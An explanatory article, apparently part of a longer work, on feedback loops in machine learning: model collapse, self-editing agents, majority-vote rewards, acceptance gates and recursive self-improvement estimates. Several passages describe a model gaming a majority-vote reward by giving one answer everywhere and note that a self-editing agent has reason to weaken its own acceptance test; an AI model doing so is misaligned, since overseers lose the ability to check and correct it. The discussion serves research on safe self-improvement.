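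Choosing outputs by preference also reduces variety. If the appeal of a model's outputs follows a bell curve and people keep the better of every two, the average appeal of the kept outputs is 0.56 standard deviations higher, but their variance is 32% lower. If each new model fits a bell curve to the kept outputs, after five generations the average has risen by 2.0 of the original standard deviations and the variance has fallen to 15% of its original value. Sampling error alone, with 100 samples per generation, would have removed only about 5% of the variance over the same five generations. With further selection, the total gain approaches 3.2 of the original standard deviations as the outputs become equally appealing.

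*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) cites two 2024 papers on opposite sides of this result. Judging by their titles, Feng and colleagues report that scaling up with synthetic data requires verification, while Ferbach and colleagues report that self-consuming models with curated data "provably optimize human preferences". A model that optimises human preferences can still lose everything that people choose less often.

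Data selection also matters when training on all the accumulated data is impractical. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that a less demanding alternative reduces collapse, particularly when combined with robust data selection. According to its title, biased selection can also trigger collapse.

### The dispute over real training sets

Researchers agree that a model deteriorates if it trains only on its predecessor's unfiltered output, but disagree about how closely this resembles the way companies train models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third, and presumably mix old human text with newer machine text. Shumailov and colleagues expect machine-written text to make human data harder to collect from the web, which would give an advantage to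 developers who collected their data early.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for an error that grows without limit, whereas Shumailov and colleagues include the early loss of rare events. A loop whose error stays bounded can still lose rare events. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) distinguishes between training on synthetic data alone, training on the accumulated data from every generation, and training on a real data set with a little synthetic data added. It reports that earlier work found the last two can avoid collapse.

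Later work has questioned how much protection a share of real data provides. According to *SIGMA* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues described in 2025 a *strong* form of collapse that persists when a constant fraction of the data is real. This can be consistent with the stability theorem of Bertrand and colleagues. A loop with half real data and a repeated bias b is stable, but it settles at an error of b, and collecting more data in the same proportions does not reduce that error. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that mixing is safe only while the synthetic share stays below a limit that depends on the task. It adds that damage can appear after a few rounds and that performance on rare subjects declines early. An average test score could therefore stay level while a model loses knowledge of rare subjects.

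The language experiments described here used models of at most 126 million parameters and ran for at most ten generations, with each model learning from a single predecessor. *SIGMA* objects that synthetic text on the web comes from many different models. If these models make different errors, the errors may partly cancel, but shared biases would still accumulate.

To apply any of these results, a developer has to know what share of the training data is synthetic. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the studies of collapse it reviews provide no procedure for making decisions about an unlabelled collection of text. An archive from before machine-written text became common sets a lower limit on the share that is human-written. If the archive makes up 10% of the training data, at least 10% is human-written. If the total then grows tenfold and the archive does not, this minimum falls to 1%.

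## Agents that change their own memory, instructions and rewards

Retraining a model takes days or months, and a company decides when to start. An agent built on a language model can also change itself while it works. Some agents grade the answers they learn from, and some edit their own code. These changes create feedback loops that run at very different speeds.

| What the agent rewrites | How often | Feedback |
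|---|---|---|
| Memory inside the network | every token | negative, with L = −b for write strength b |
| Stored notes and solutions | every task | positive, because the agent copies old mistakes |
| Instructions | every revision | negative, around the accuracy where repairs and new errors balance |
| Rewards | every training update | positive near an even split, negative near certainty |
| Code and learning process | every accepted edit | depends on the acceptance test |

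### Memory inside the network

A standard Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear-attention models avoid this by compressing the text into a matrix S of fixed size. For each token the network produces a *key* k and a *value* v, and multiplying S by the key should return the value. The *delta rule* reads the memory first and then corrects part of the error:

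S → S + b(v − Sk)kᵀ,

where b is the write strength. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) shows that this is a gradient step on the squared error. If the key has length one, the step multiplies the error v − Sk by 1 − b. This is an accumulating loop with L = −b, so repeated writes of the same pair remove the error smoothly at b = 0.5 and with alternating signs at b = 1.5. At b = 2.5, an error of 8 becomes −12, then 18, then −27.

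The derivation in *OSDN* (2026) implies that the loop gain L is −b times the squared length of the key, where b is the write strength. A moderate write strength of 0.6 is therefore unstable for a key of length 2, since L is −2.4. According to *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026), the widely used Gated DeltaNet design prevents this by rescaling every key to length one and keeping b between 0 and 1.

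Older linear-attention models add vkᵀ to the memory without reading it first. If the correct value is 3 and the same key-value pair arrives four times, the memory returns 3, 6, 9 and 12. The stored error has no effect on the next write, so L = 0 and nothing corrects it. Multiplying the old memory by 0.9 before each write limits the growth, but if the pair keeps arriving, the returned value settles at 30, ten times the correct value.

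*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) derives a long-run limit on the size of a delta-rule memory. The limit does not depend on text length or on any forgetting, but it is loose if the keys rarely point in some direction. With two-dimensional keys spread evenly, the mean squared size of the memory is at most 4 times that of the values. If only 1% of the keys' squared length lies along one direction, the limit rises to 200 times.

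Writing to one key also changes the value returned for any key that overlaps with it. Suppose two keys of length one have an overlap of 0.6, and the memory returns the correct value of 10 for the first. It then returns 6 for the second, whose correct value is 0. A full-strength write corrects the second value but lowers the first to 6.4. Rewriting the first pair then leaves an error of 2.16 on the second, so the errors fade only if both pairs keep arriving.

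### Eigenvalue limits and growth without writing

Keeping b between 0 and 1 also restricts what the network can compute. A write multiplies the part of the memory along the key by 1 − b and leaves the rest unchanged, so the eigenvalues of the update lie between 0 and 1. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that a finite-precision network with this restriction cannot tell whether sequences of arbitrary length contain an odd or even number of 1s. A multiplier of −1 makes the task easy, because changing the state from h to 1 − h at every 1 keeps it alternating between 0 and 1.

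This is the borderline oscillation at L = −2, which the network uses to count. *DeltaProduct* (2025) notes that doubling b is enough to give DeltaNet the wider range of −1 to 1. Grazzi and colleagues trained modified models with up to 1.3 billion parameters without loss of stability. These models performed comparably to the originals on ordinary text, and the modified DeltaNet predicted code and mathematics better.

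Eigenvalues within this range do not guarantee stability if the update changes from token to token. Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 design, gives each coordinate of the key its own erase gate. It therefore reads along one direction and erases along another. Take a two-part memory and two erasures:

- A changes (x, y) to (x − 0.48y, 0.64y).
- B changes (x, y) to (0.64x, y − 0.48x).

Each has eigenvalues 1 and 0.64, so repeating either one alone never produces lasting growth. Alternating them multiplies the memory by about 1.16 per pair. Starting from (10, −10), it grows about 1,400-fold in 100 tokens and exceeds the largest number that the usual 32-bit format can store after about 1,200, although the network writes nothing new. (These erasures correspond to keys (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) with gates of 0 and 1, and gates slightly inside that range also produce growth.)

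Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, found this kind of growth in real training on sequences of about 64,000 tokens. Three of eight pretraining runs and four of eight post-training runs failed. When they replayed one failure, the memory overflowed at token 52,736. They then set every write after the first 64 to zero. The memories of two older designs shrank, but Gated DeltaNet-2's kept growing.

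A normal training loss did not rule out the problem. One run finished successfully even though an entry in its memory had reached 3 × 10³⁶. In the failed run, nearly all of the memory's content had collapsed into a single direction before the overflow, so the network had lost most of its storage while the loss still looked normal.

Zhang and colleagues made the network read and erase along the same direction, which prevents an erasure from enlarging the memory. In models with 1.6 billion parameters, the change also raised the average score on a 128,000-token retrieval test by 6.8 points.

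Other designs let the network learn to modify its own update rule, as in Hope, which Behrouz and colleagues introduced in *Nested Learning* (2025). If such a network sets its own write strength b, then b becomes part of the state, like the correction gain g that a learning rule kept raising.

### Notes that repeat old mistakes

Many agents save their solutions as text and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. This allows an agent to improve without any change to its weights, but it can also copy its own mistakes. Suppose that an agent makes a new mistake on 5% of tasks and consults one stored solution for each task. If that solution is wrong, the agent repeats the error 80% of the time. When a share q of the stored solutions is wrong, the next one is wrong with a probability of roughly

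0.05 + 0.8q.

The gain is +0.8, and the share of wrong notes settles at 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 25%. It gets there slowly if the agent keeps everything, because each new note is a smaller share of the total than the last. A store that starts with 100 notes, 5 of them wrong, has an error rate of 9% at 300 notes, 15% at 3,200 and 20% at about 100,000. A trial lasting a few hundred tasks would therefore greatly underestimate the final error rate.

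Deleting notes at random makes the share of wrong notes reach 25% sooner but does not lower that figure. With a checker that rejects half of the wrong solutions and none of the correct ones, the share settles at 4.5% instead, and the agent's own error rate settles at 8.6%. Even this mediocre checker prevents most of the errors, because each wrong solution it rejects would have led to more.

Xiong and colleagues studied this loop in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). They found that agents tend to repeat a stored output when the new task resembles the old one, and that errors in stored solutions spread to later tasks. Selecting which solutions to add and delete improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over keeping everything. The gain depended on the quality of the selection, which is consistent with the simple model.

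An agent's running record of a long task is also part of its state. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, describe how intermediate results and error messages can crowd out the original request until the agent pursues a different goal. They propose a fast loop that regularly repeats the request in the record, and a slow loop that revises the goal only after repeated failure, if necessary by asking a person. The repeated request is an anchor because the agent's own output cannot alter it. This is a position paper that applies Ashby's two-loop design to agents, so how often the request must be repeated still has to be determined by experiment.

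### Agents that rewrite their instructions

An agent's instructions affect every task it performs, so one bad edit can do much more damage than one bad note. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, measured the repairs and the damage from such edits. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, answered 180 questions using a short page of instructions. It was then given one question it had failed, with the correct answer, and rewrote the page.

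With the original page, the model was 79.4% accurate. After a rewrite, it correctly answered 28% of the questions it had previously failed but got 31% of the previously correct ones wrong. Because it had started with far more correct answers than failures, accuracy fell by 19 points on average. In a second version, the researcher added three false rules to the page, such as rounding every result to the nearest ten, which lowered accuracy to 53.3%. Rewrites then corrected 25% of the failures and made 11% of the correct answers wrong, a net gain of 5.4 points.

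If an edit repairs a share r of the failures and breaks a share c of the correct answers, accuracy A changes as

A → A + r(1 − A) − cA.

The loop gain is −(r + c), and accuracy settles at r/(r + c). That would be 47% with the rates from the original page and 69% with those from the planted-rule page. The feedback is negative and stable, but the equilibrium is poor. These values are not forecasts, because the rates would change as the instructions changed. They do show why the same kind of edit can improve a weak agent and harm a good one.

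More than half of the newly broken answers failed because of their form, such as running past the length limit. Many rewrites had altered the line with instructions for reasoning briefly and presenting the answer. In a second study, the software added that line itself, so the editor could not change it. Edits to the original instructions then lowered accuracy on new questions by 0.2 to 1.0 points. Protecting the line probably explains much of the improvement, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

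Screening also reduced the damage. The agent made up to three attempts and kept the first that did not lower its score on a separate set of questions. For a second model, Phi-4-mini, this cut the share of correct answers lost from 14.0% to 9.6% for full rewrites, and from 15.0% to 7.9% for edits to one part of the page. The screen worked by rejecting bad edits and did not improve the edits the agent proposed.

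Repeated editing helped only when there was a clear fault to remove. After eight screened steps, accuracy on new questions rose by 13 to 15 points when the starting instructions contained a planted faulty rule, but by less than one point when editing started from the original page. Editing also helped with faults that nobody had planted. An agent that wrote small programs to query a shop database kept comparing dollars with cents, and edits aimed at such systematic errors raised its accuracy by 9.8 points. However, the researcher had told the editor which part of the program or guide to change, so the agent did not have to find the fault.

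### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning normally needs someone, or some program, to check the answers. A model can instead answer the same question many times and reward whichever answer is most common. Let p be the share of its attempts that give answer A rather than answer B. Each update moves p towards the majority by

0.5p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) appears because the learner compares its attempts with each other. If they all agree, there is no difference to learn from and learning stops.

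| Update | p, starting at 0.55 | p, starting at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Two models that start out almost identical become certain of opposite answers, regardless of which answer is true. At p = 0.5 the feedback is positive and very strong, because even a tiny majority moves the model by the full amount. With only three attempts per vote, the sampled majority can differ by chance from the answer the model slightly favors, and the average loop gain L at p = 0.5 is +0.375. Near certainty L is −0.5, so the model returns to its answer after a small disturbance.

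The method can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model answers 70 questions correctly in 75% of attempts and another 30 in 25% of attempts. Training raises its average accuracy from 60% to 70%, because it learns to give its majority answer every time. But it now never answers the 30 harder questions correctly, whereas before training, ten attempts at one of them would have included a correct answer 94% of the time.

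Zuo and colleagues tested this reward in *TTRL* (2025). Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the unlabelled questions of a mathematics competition roughly tripled its accuracy, from about 13% to 40%. The trained model also did better than the original model's majority vote, which the simple calculation rules out because it treats each question separately. In a real network, learning on one question changes the answers to others and can turn a wrong majority into a correct one.

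This sharing of weights can also make failure worse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues found that majority rewards at first worked about as well as rewards based on the true answers. With longer training, accuracy collapsed while the model kept earning high rewards. It had learned to give the same answer to every question, which guarantees agreement.

Stopping early, taking the majority answers from a fixed earlier model, or training on easier questions could avoid or delay the collapse. Stopping early requires some questions with known answers to show when accuracy starts to fall. With a fixed earlier model, the learner's new answers no longer change the labels used to reward it, though the labels keep that model's mistakes. Easier questions help because the majority answer is more often correct at the start.

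If a share a of the updates on a question rewards the correct answer and the rest reward a wrong majority answer, the push towards the correct answer is proportional to 2a − 1, so it reverses the error only if a exceeds one half. A few verified rewards therefore help less than a little real data did in the earlier results on retraining, where even 1% kept a model's variance well above zero. Once the model no longer produces the correct answer, no reward can reinforce it.

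By contrast, showing the model correct solutions can raise the probability of answers it no longer gives. If this adds 0.05(1 − p) to each update, where p is now the share of correct answers, p settles at 10% instead of zero when the majority answer is wrong. If the coefficient is above 0.25 instead of 0.05, correct answers become the majority.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) proposes a similar pull for learned rewards. The agent mixes a fixed reference into every update of its reward model and rejects updates that move the model too far from that reference. In the reported runs, the agent had no set of real human preferences, so the reference was neutral and could limit drift but not correct a mistaken preference.

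A coding agent can also write its own tests. In Sengupta's system, a model turns a bug report into small programs that should fail on the faulty code and pass on a corrected version. The agent keeps a test only if it fails on the faulty code. Running the tests on the actual code provides information that a majority vote lacks. The tests can still miss the real bug, so the system labels a patch that passes them "promising", and separate tests at the end show whether it worked.

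### Does a failure steer the next edit?

An agent can also rewrite the code around its language model, including its tools and the way it searches for solutions. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents and picks one as a parent. A language model analyzes a task the parent failed and proposes an improvement, and a coding agent then changes the parent's code. Scores on software tasks determine which of the resulting agents join the archive. In the main run, the starting agent solved 20% of the test tasks and the best later agent solved 50%.

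This looks like negative feedback, with each failure prompting its own correction. Rong He tested that interpretation with the system's public logs. DGM usually chooses at random which failed task will prompt an edit. If the edits tend to correct the failures that prompt them, the new agent should solve the chosen task more often than the other tasks its parent failed. The new agent solved the chosen task after 12 of 145 edits, compared with an expected 16.4 if the choice made no difference. The test would very probably have detected an advantage of 10 percentage points.

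An edit can still be useful without favouring the task that prompted it, for example by fixing a fault that causes every failure. DGM's instructions call for general improvements, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failed task. In the instruction experiments, the editor saw both the failure and the correct answer, and its edits did favour the task that prompted them. Qwen3-4B repaired a question 20 points more often after seeing that question than after seeing another from the same category. For Phi-4-mini the difference was 7 points, too small to rule out chance. Melcer and colleagues had earlier found that automatic prompt improvement worked about as well with deliberately wrong feedback.

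Selection alone could have produced DGM's rise, though other mechanisms may also have contributed. In simulations where edits had an average effect of zero, and the spread and noise matched those measured in the logs, the best agent typically reached 51%. In a real run that always edited the latest working agent, regardless of score, the highest score in 80 rounds was 23%.

On this account, the system resembles Ashby's homeostat, which changed its connections at random until it found a set that worked. The useful negative feedback comes from the step that keeps or discards each edit, so how well that step chooses matters more than the explanation given for the edit.

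### Limits on what a self-changing learner can learn

An agent that keeps every edit that improves its score can overfit if it also enlarges the set of rules it can choose from. Suppose an agent separates two classes of points on a line with a polynomial, and raises the degree whenever that improves the fit. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any labels on ten different points. If the labels are assigned by tossing a coin, its training error falls to zero, but it still gets half of all new points wrong on average.

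The *VC dimension* measures this flexibility as the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) applies this measure to the family of all predictors that a self-modifying agent can reach. The paper proves that some finite number of examples is enough for reliable learning, whatever the source of the data, if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension.

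Checking each version of the agent separately is not enough. An agent that uses one fixed predictor has a VC dimension of zero at that moment, but if its edits can replace that predictor with any other, the family of predictors it can reach is unlimited. Changing only the training method neither enlarges the family nor makes an unlimited family learnable. Reducing capability can also do harm. In one example, an agent that switches to a fixed, finite memory can no longer learn a simple threshold.

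The proposed *Two-Gate* rule is meant to preserve learnability. An edit must keep the agent inside a family chosen in advance, with VC dimension limited to K. It must also lower the error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely measurement error and τ is the required improvement.

Suppose ε is 2 points and τ is 1, so the measured error has to fall by 5 points for an edit to be accepted. If it falls from 30% to 25%, the old true error was at least 28% and the new one is at most 27%. Each accepted edit therefore lowers the true error by at least 1 point. If the true error starts at 30% and can't go below 10%, the agent can accept at most 20 edits. The true error serves as a Lyapunov function for the sequence of accepted edits.

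The theorem assumes that all data come independently from one unchanging source. An agent that influences its own data, like the lenders and recommenders described earlier, violates this assumption. The guarantee also requires a number of validation examples roughly proportional to K/ε². With K = 1 million and ε = 0.02, that would be about 2.5 billion examples, taking the unspecified constant as one.

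Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often generalise well despite an enormous VC dimension. Exceeding the limit removes a worst-case guarantee but does not mean learning will fail. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it does not show how often real agents have this problem.

### Acceptance tests for a stream of edits

An agent that tests many edits will eventually find one that looks good by chance. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, roughly the level in the DGM logs, the best of 100 useless edits will typically appear to gain about 8 points. Repeatedly checking an unfinished test causes a similar problem, because the agent can stop when the results happen to look good.

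Sengupta addresses both problems with *anytime-valid* tests, which keep their stated error rate however often the agent checks the results. The system freezes the language model and allows changes only to the surrounding software and a small component that selects strategies. To test a software edit, it runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a cautious lower estimate of the gain. It then subtracts an allowance for how far the edit has shifted the results, and accepts the edit only if the remainder is above a set tolerance.

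A fixed error budget covers all the edits. With a total budget of 5%, the permitted chance of a mistaken acceptance falls as follows.

| Confirmation number | Share of the budget, as a probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.61% |
| 10 | 0.026% |
| 100 | 0.0007% |

These chances never add up to more than 5%, however long the agent runs. Under a standard bound, the hundredth confirmation needs only about 3.4 times as many tasks as the first to detect the same gain. But if the tolerance allows small losses, an agent could accept a long series of slightly harmful edits without exceeding the 5% limit.

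The individual statistical tests have published proofs, but Sengupta states that nobody has proved their combination safe when the agent proposes the edits. Allowing for shifted results also requires a known limit on how much an edit can change the agent's environment.

Sengupta left this acceptance test out of the live runs to save time, so the experiments provide little evidence about it. With the rest of the system active, one model solved 28 of 52 software tasks instead of 24, and another solved 34 instead of 29. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could account for much of the difference.

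Many proposed code edits in the same system could not be applied because they referred to code that an earlier patch had already replaced. The failures had appeared to come from formatting marks that the model copied into the edits, so removing the marks was a plausible repair, but a simpler test showed that this fixed none of 34 recorded failures.

### How much freedom to allow

The DGM logs contain some evidence for letting agents edit themselves freely. On the software tasks, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when each agent edited itself, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. The original agent's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of its run to 23% in the second, as its descendants became less like it. Edits guided by a goal the designers had written raised the score about as much as edits based on the agent's own diagnosis (0.34 versus 0.33 points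 on average).

A strict gate can also block progress by rejecting an edit that helps only in combination with a later one, and a very strict gate may never accept any edit. DGM avoids this by keeping many agents in its archive, so a weaker agent can still become a parent. Gates also cannot create abilities because, as Sengupta points out, they can only choose among behaviours that the frozen model already produces.

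The evidence for gating comes from systems that ran without it. DGM stayed close to its starting score without selection among its edits, unscreened rewrites lowered the score of a good set of instructions by 19 points, and unchecked majority rewards ended in collapse. These results support a gate on the version that goes into use more than a gate on every experiment. An agent could try any edit on a separate copy, keep failed edits that look promising for later, and use a new version only after it passes a test. Sengupta's system similarly saves a good software patch even when it rejects the edited agent that wrote it.

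The agent must not be able to change the test that its edits have to pass. An agent that benefits from passing more edits has a reason to weaken that test. Wang and colleagues' guarantee applies only if the test stays fixed or changes only in ways that preserve its limit on capacity. Another rule must then enforce that condition, and that rule needs the same protection. They do not claim to have solved this regress. In practice, the last test has to run on a system that the agent cannot edit, controlled by people who can refuse a change.

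## AI systems that help to build their successors

An AI company's research programme is also a self-learning system. Researchers use the current model to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, which they then use to train the next model. This loop is much slower than an agent editing its own code, and it runs through people, data centres and training data. Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses *recursive self-improvement* to mean that an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point. Other writers use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to its own improvement.

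When machines design their successors, whether the loop accelerates depends on how much one gain in ability adds to the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His premise does not guarantee his conclusion. If each machine designs a better one but each improvement is half the size of the last, improvements of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20.

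### Multiplying and adding elasticities

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the loop into links that researchers can try to measure. The loop starts with *algorithmic efficiency*, A, which doubles when a new method reaches the same level of ability with half the training compute (the amount of calculation used for training). A affects its own rate of improvement in two ways. Known methods can make new ones easier or harder to find, and better methods also produce more capable models, which speed up the search for further methods.

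The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Multiplying the elasticities along each path and adding the products gives the total effect of A on its own rate of improvement.

In an invented example, the direct effect is 0.4. A 1% rise in A also raises capability by 0.8%, and each 1% rise in capability speeds up the search for new methods by 0.5%. The total effect is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. If models become more useful to researchers and the 0.5 rises to 0.9, the total effect becomes 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12.

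The condition for what Cunningham and colleagues call *self-sustaining acceleration* is a total above one. If the total is 0.8, a 1% rise in A increases the yearly improvement by only 0.8%, so the improvement shrinks relative to A. The table shows the effect if the first doubling of A takes one year and the company never adds staff or computers.

| Total elasticity | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
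|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 1.74 years | 3.48 years | 20.2 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.12 | 0.92 years | 0.72 years | 0.47 years | 7.1 years |

If the total stayed at 1.12 for ever, A would become infinite after 12.5 years. In practice the elasticities would change long before that.

This threshold differs from the stability limits of a correcting loop. A replacing loop with a gain of 0.8 settles, but here each improvement adds to the methods already known, so A grows without limit even when the total elasticity, E, is 0.8. By the sign test, the feedback on A is positive whenever E is above zero. The threshold of one comes from applying the same test to the growth rate, g. If E is constant, g changes at the rate (E − 1)g², so it falls when E is below one and rises when E is above one.

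### Where 15% and 9% come from

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI labour and the computing used for experiments into one quantity, *research effort*. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. The condition then requires the product of three numbers to exceed one.

- The *return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
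- The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5 index points for each unit of the natural logarithm of A. This figure comes from comparing models' scores with their training compute, where a tenfold increase adds about 15 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms ten times as efficient would add the same.
- The effect of capability on research effort is the unknown. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per index point.

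Raising capability by one point requires algorithms about 15% better, which take about 15% more research effort to develop. If the extra point increases research effort by at least about 15%, the acceleration can sustain itself.

The estimate of 9% comes from a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when studies had not clearly shown any speed-up. The result is about 9% per point, which makes the three-part product about 0.56.

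Both percentages are rough. The survey was about a different model from the one that was scored, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would give only 4% per point. The 15% threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The next table keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year.

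| Yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the tenfold estimate, 9% would be above the threshold. But if research effort is also growing tenfold a year, the threshold goes back up to 15%. Research effort may well be growing faster than before, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

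The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first 8 points made staff 1.3 times as productive and the other 8 accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the return would have been 3% per point at first and 14% later, which is close to the threshold.

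Two of the paper's authors work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a July 2026 note for METR, they called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Bottlenecks lower the gain

A *bottleneck* is an input that limits progress when it does not grow with the others. Suppose that a project takes five days of thinking and coding, then five days of waiting for experiments. A model that makes the staff think and code four times as fast shortens the project from 10 days to 6.25, a speedup of 1.6 times. Another fourfold gain shortens it to 5.3 days, a further speedup of only 1.18 times, and no gain in the staff's speed can shorten it below the five days spent waiting for experiments.

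In this example, the elasticity of research speed to staff speed equals the share of time spent on the staff's own work, which falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.06. In the earlier hypothetical loop, a shortage of computing power for experiments that cut the 0.9 to 0.45 would lower the total from 1.12 to 0.76 and end the acceleration.

Experiments are a plausible bottleneck because they use so much compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A better model might choose more informative experiments and so need fewer. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

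Training compute can also limit the loop. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, so some new methods may help only a laboratory that keeps enlarging its runs. In an extreme case, capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, and raising A further adds nothing. However, researchers may have developed methods for large runs because compute was growing. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

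Better data may account for much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress. Filtering the text used for initial training seems to give a one-time gain. But AI systems could help make other kinds of data, such as the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, so the limit on gains from data may be easier to raise.

People become the bottleneck if models can write code but cannot judge which ideas deserve an experiment. Models seem to be getting better at this judgment. When Anthropic compared research decisions by its models and its staff, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, versus 50% for models released in 2025. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes another test, in which two researchers made modest progress on an AI safety problem in about a week. A group of AI agents came close to solving it in 800 hours of combined work, although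 people had chosen the problem.

Agents can also run out of easy improvements. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap gains at first, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns declined much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run, so they are weak evidence about how far other agents could go.

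Some shortages can ease as models improve, because better models earn more revenue, which pays for more computing and data. Including these economic loops turns the condition for accelerating growth into an eigenvalue test, like the one for a learner with several weights. The loops could make growth accelerate even where the algorithmic loop alone would not. But applying the test requires five more elasticities, and some of them have little direct evidence. Data centres also take a long time to build, and as in the earlier positive loops, this delay slows the acceleration but does not change the threshold. Local opposition can stop data centres from being built at all.

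### What the laboratories measured

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said such figures probably overstate the real gain in productivity.

In another July note, METR (2026) estimated that producing eight times as much code would make researchers about 2.3 to 2.7 times as productive, if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The real figure would be lower if AI writes longer code for the same job, or code nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic's Mythos system card put the overall uplift to the company's research at "well short of" twofold.

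Surveys are especially hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The staff survey behind the conclusion had too small a sample, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

METR then studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. Its report of 5 November, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times.

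Anthropic's own estimates of the research speed-up were below a factor of two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a factor of at least 1.5 and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The models that speed up research may therefore be months ahead of those that people outside the company can test.

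METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new type of model can speed up progress without feedback from AI to research.

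The index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. The years used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that revealing the exact causes would help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much, and he promised a separate analysis from Anthropic.

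### A doubled pace and the threshold

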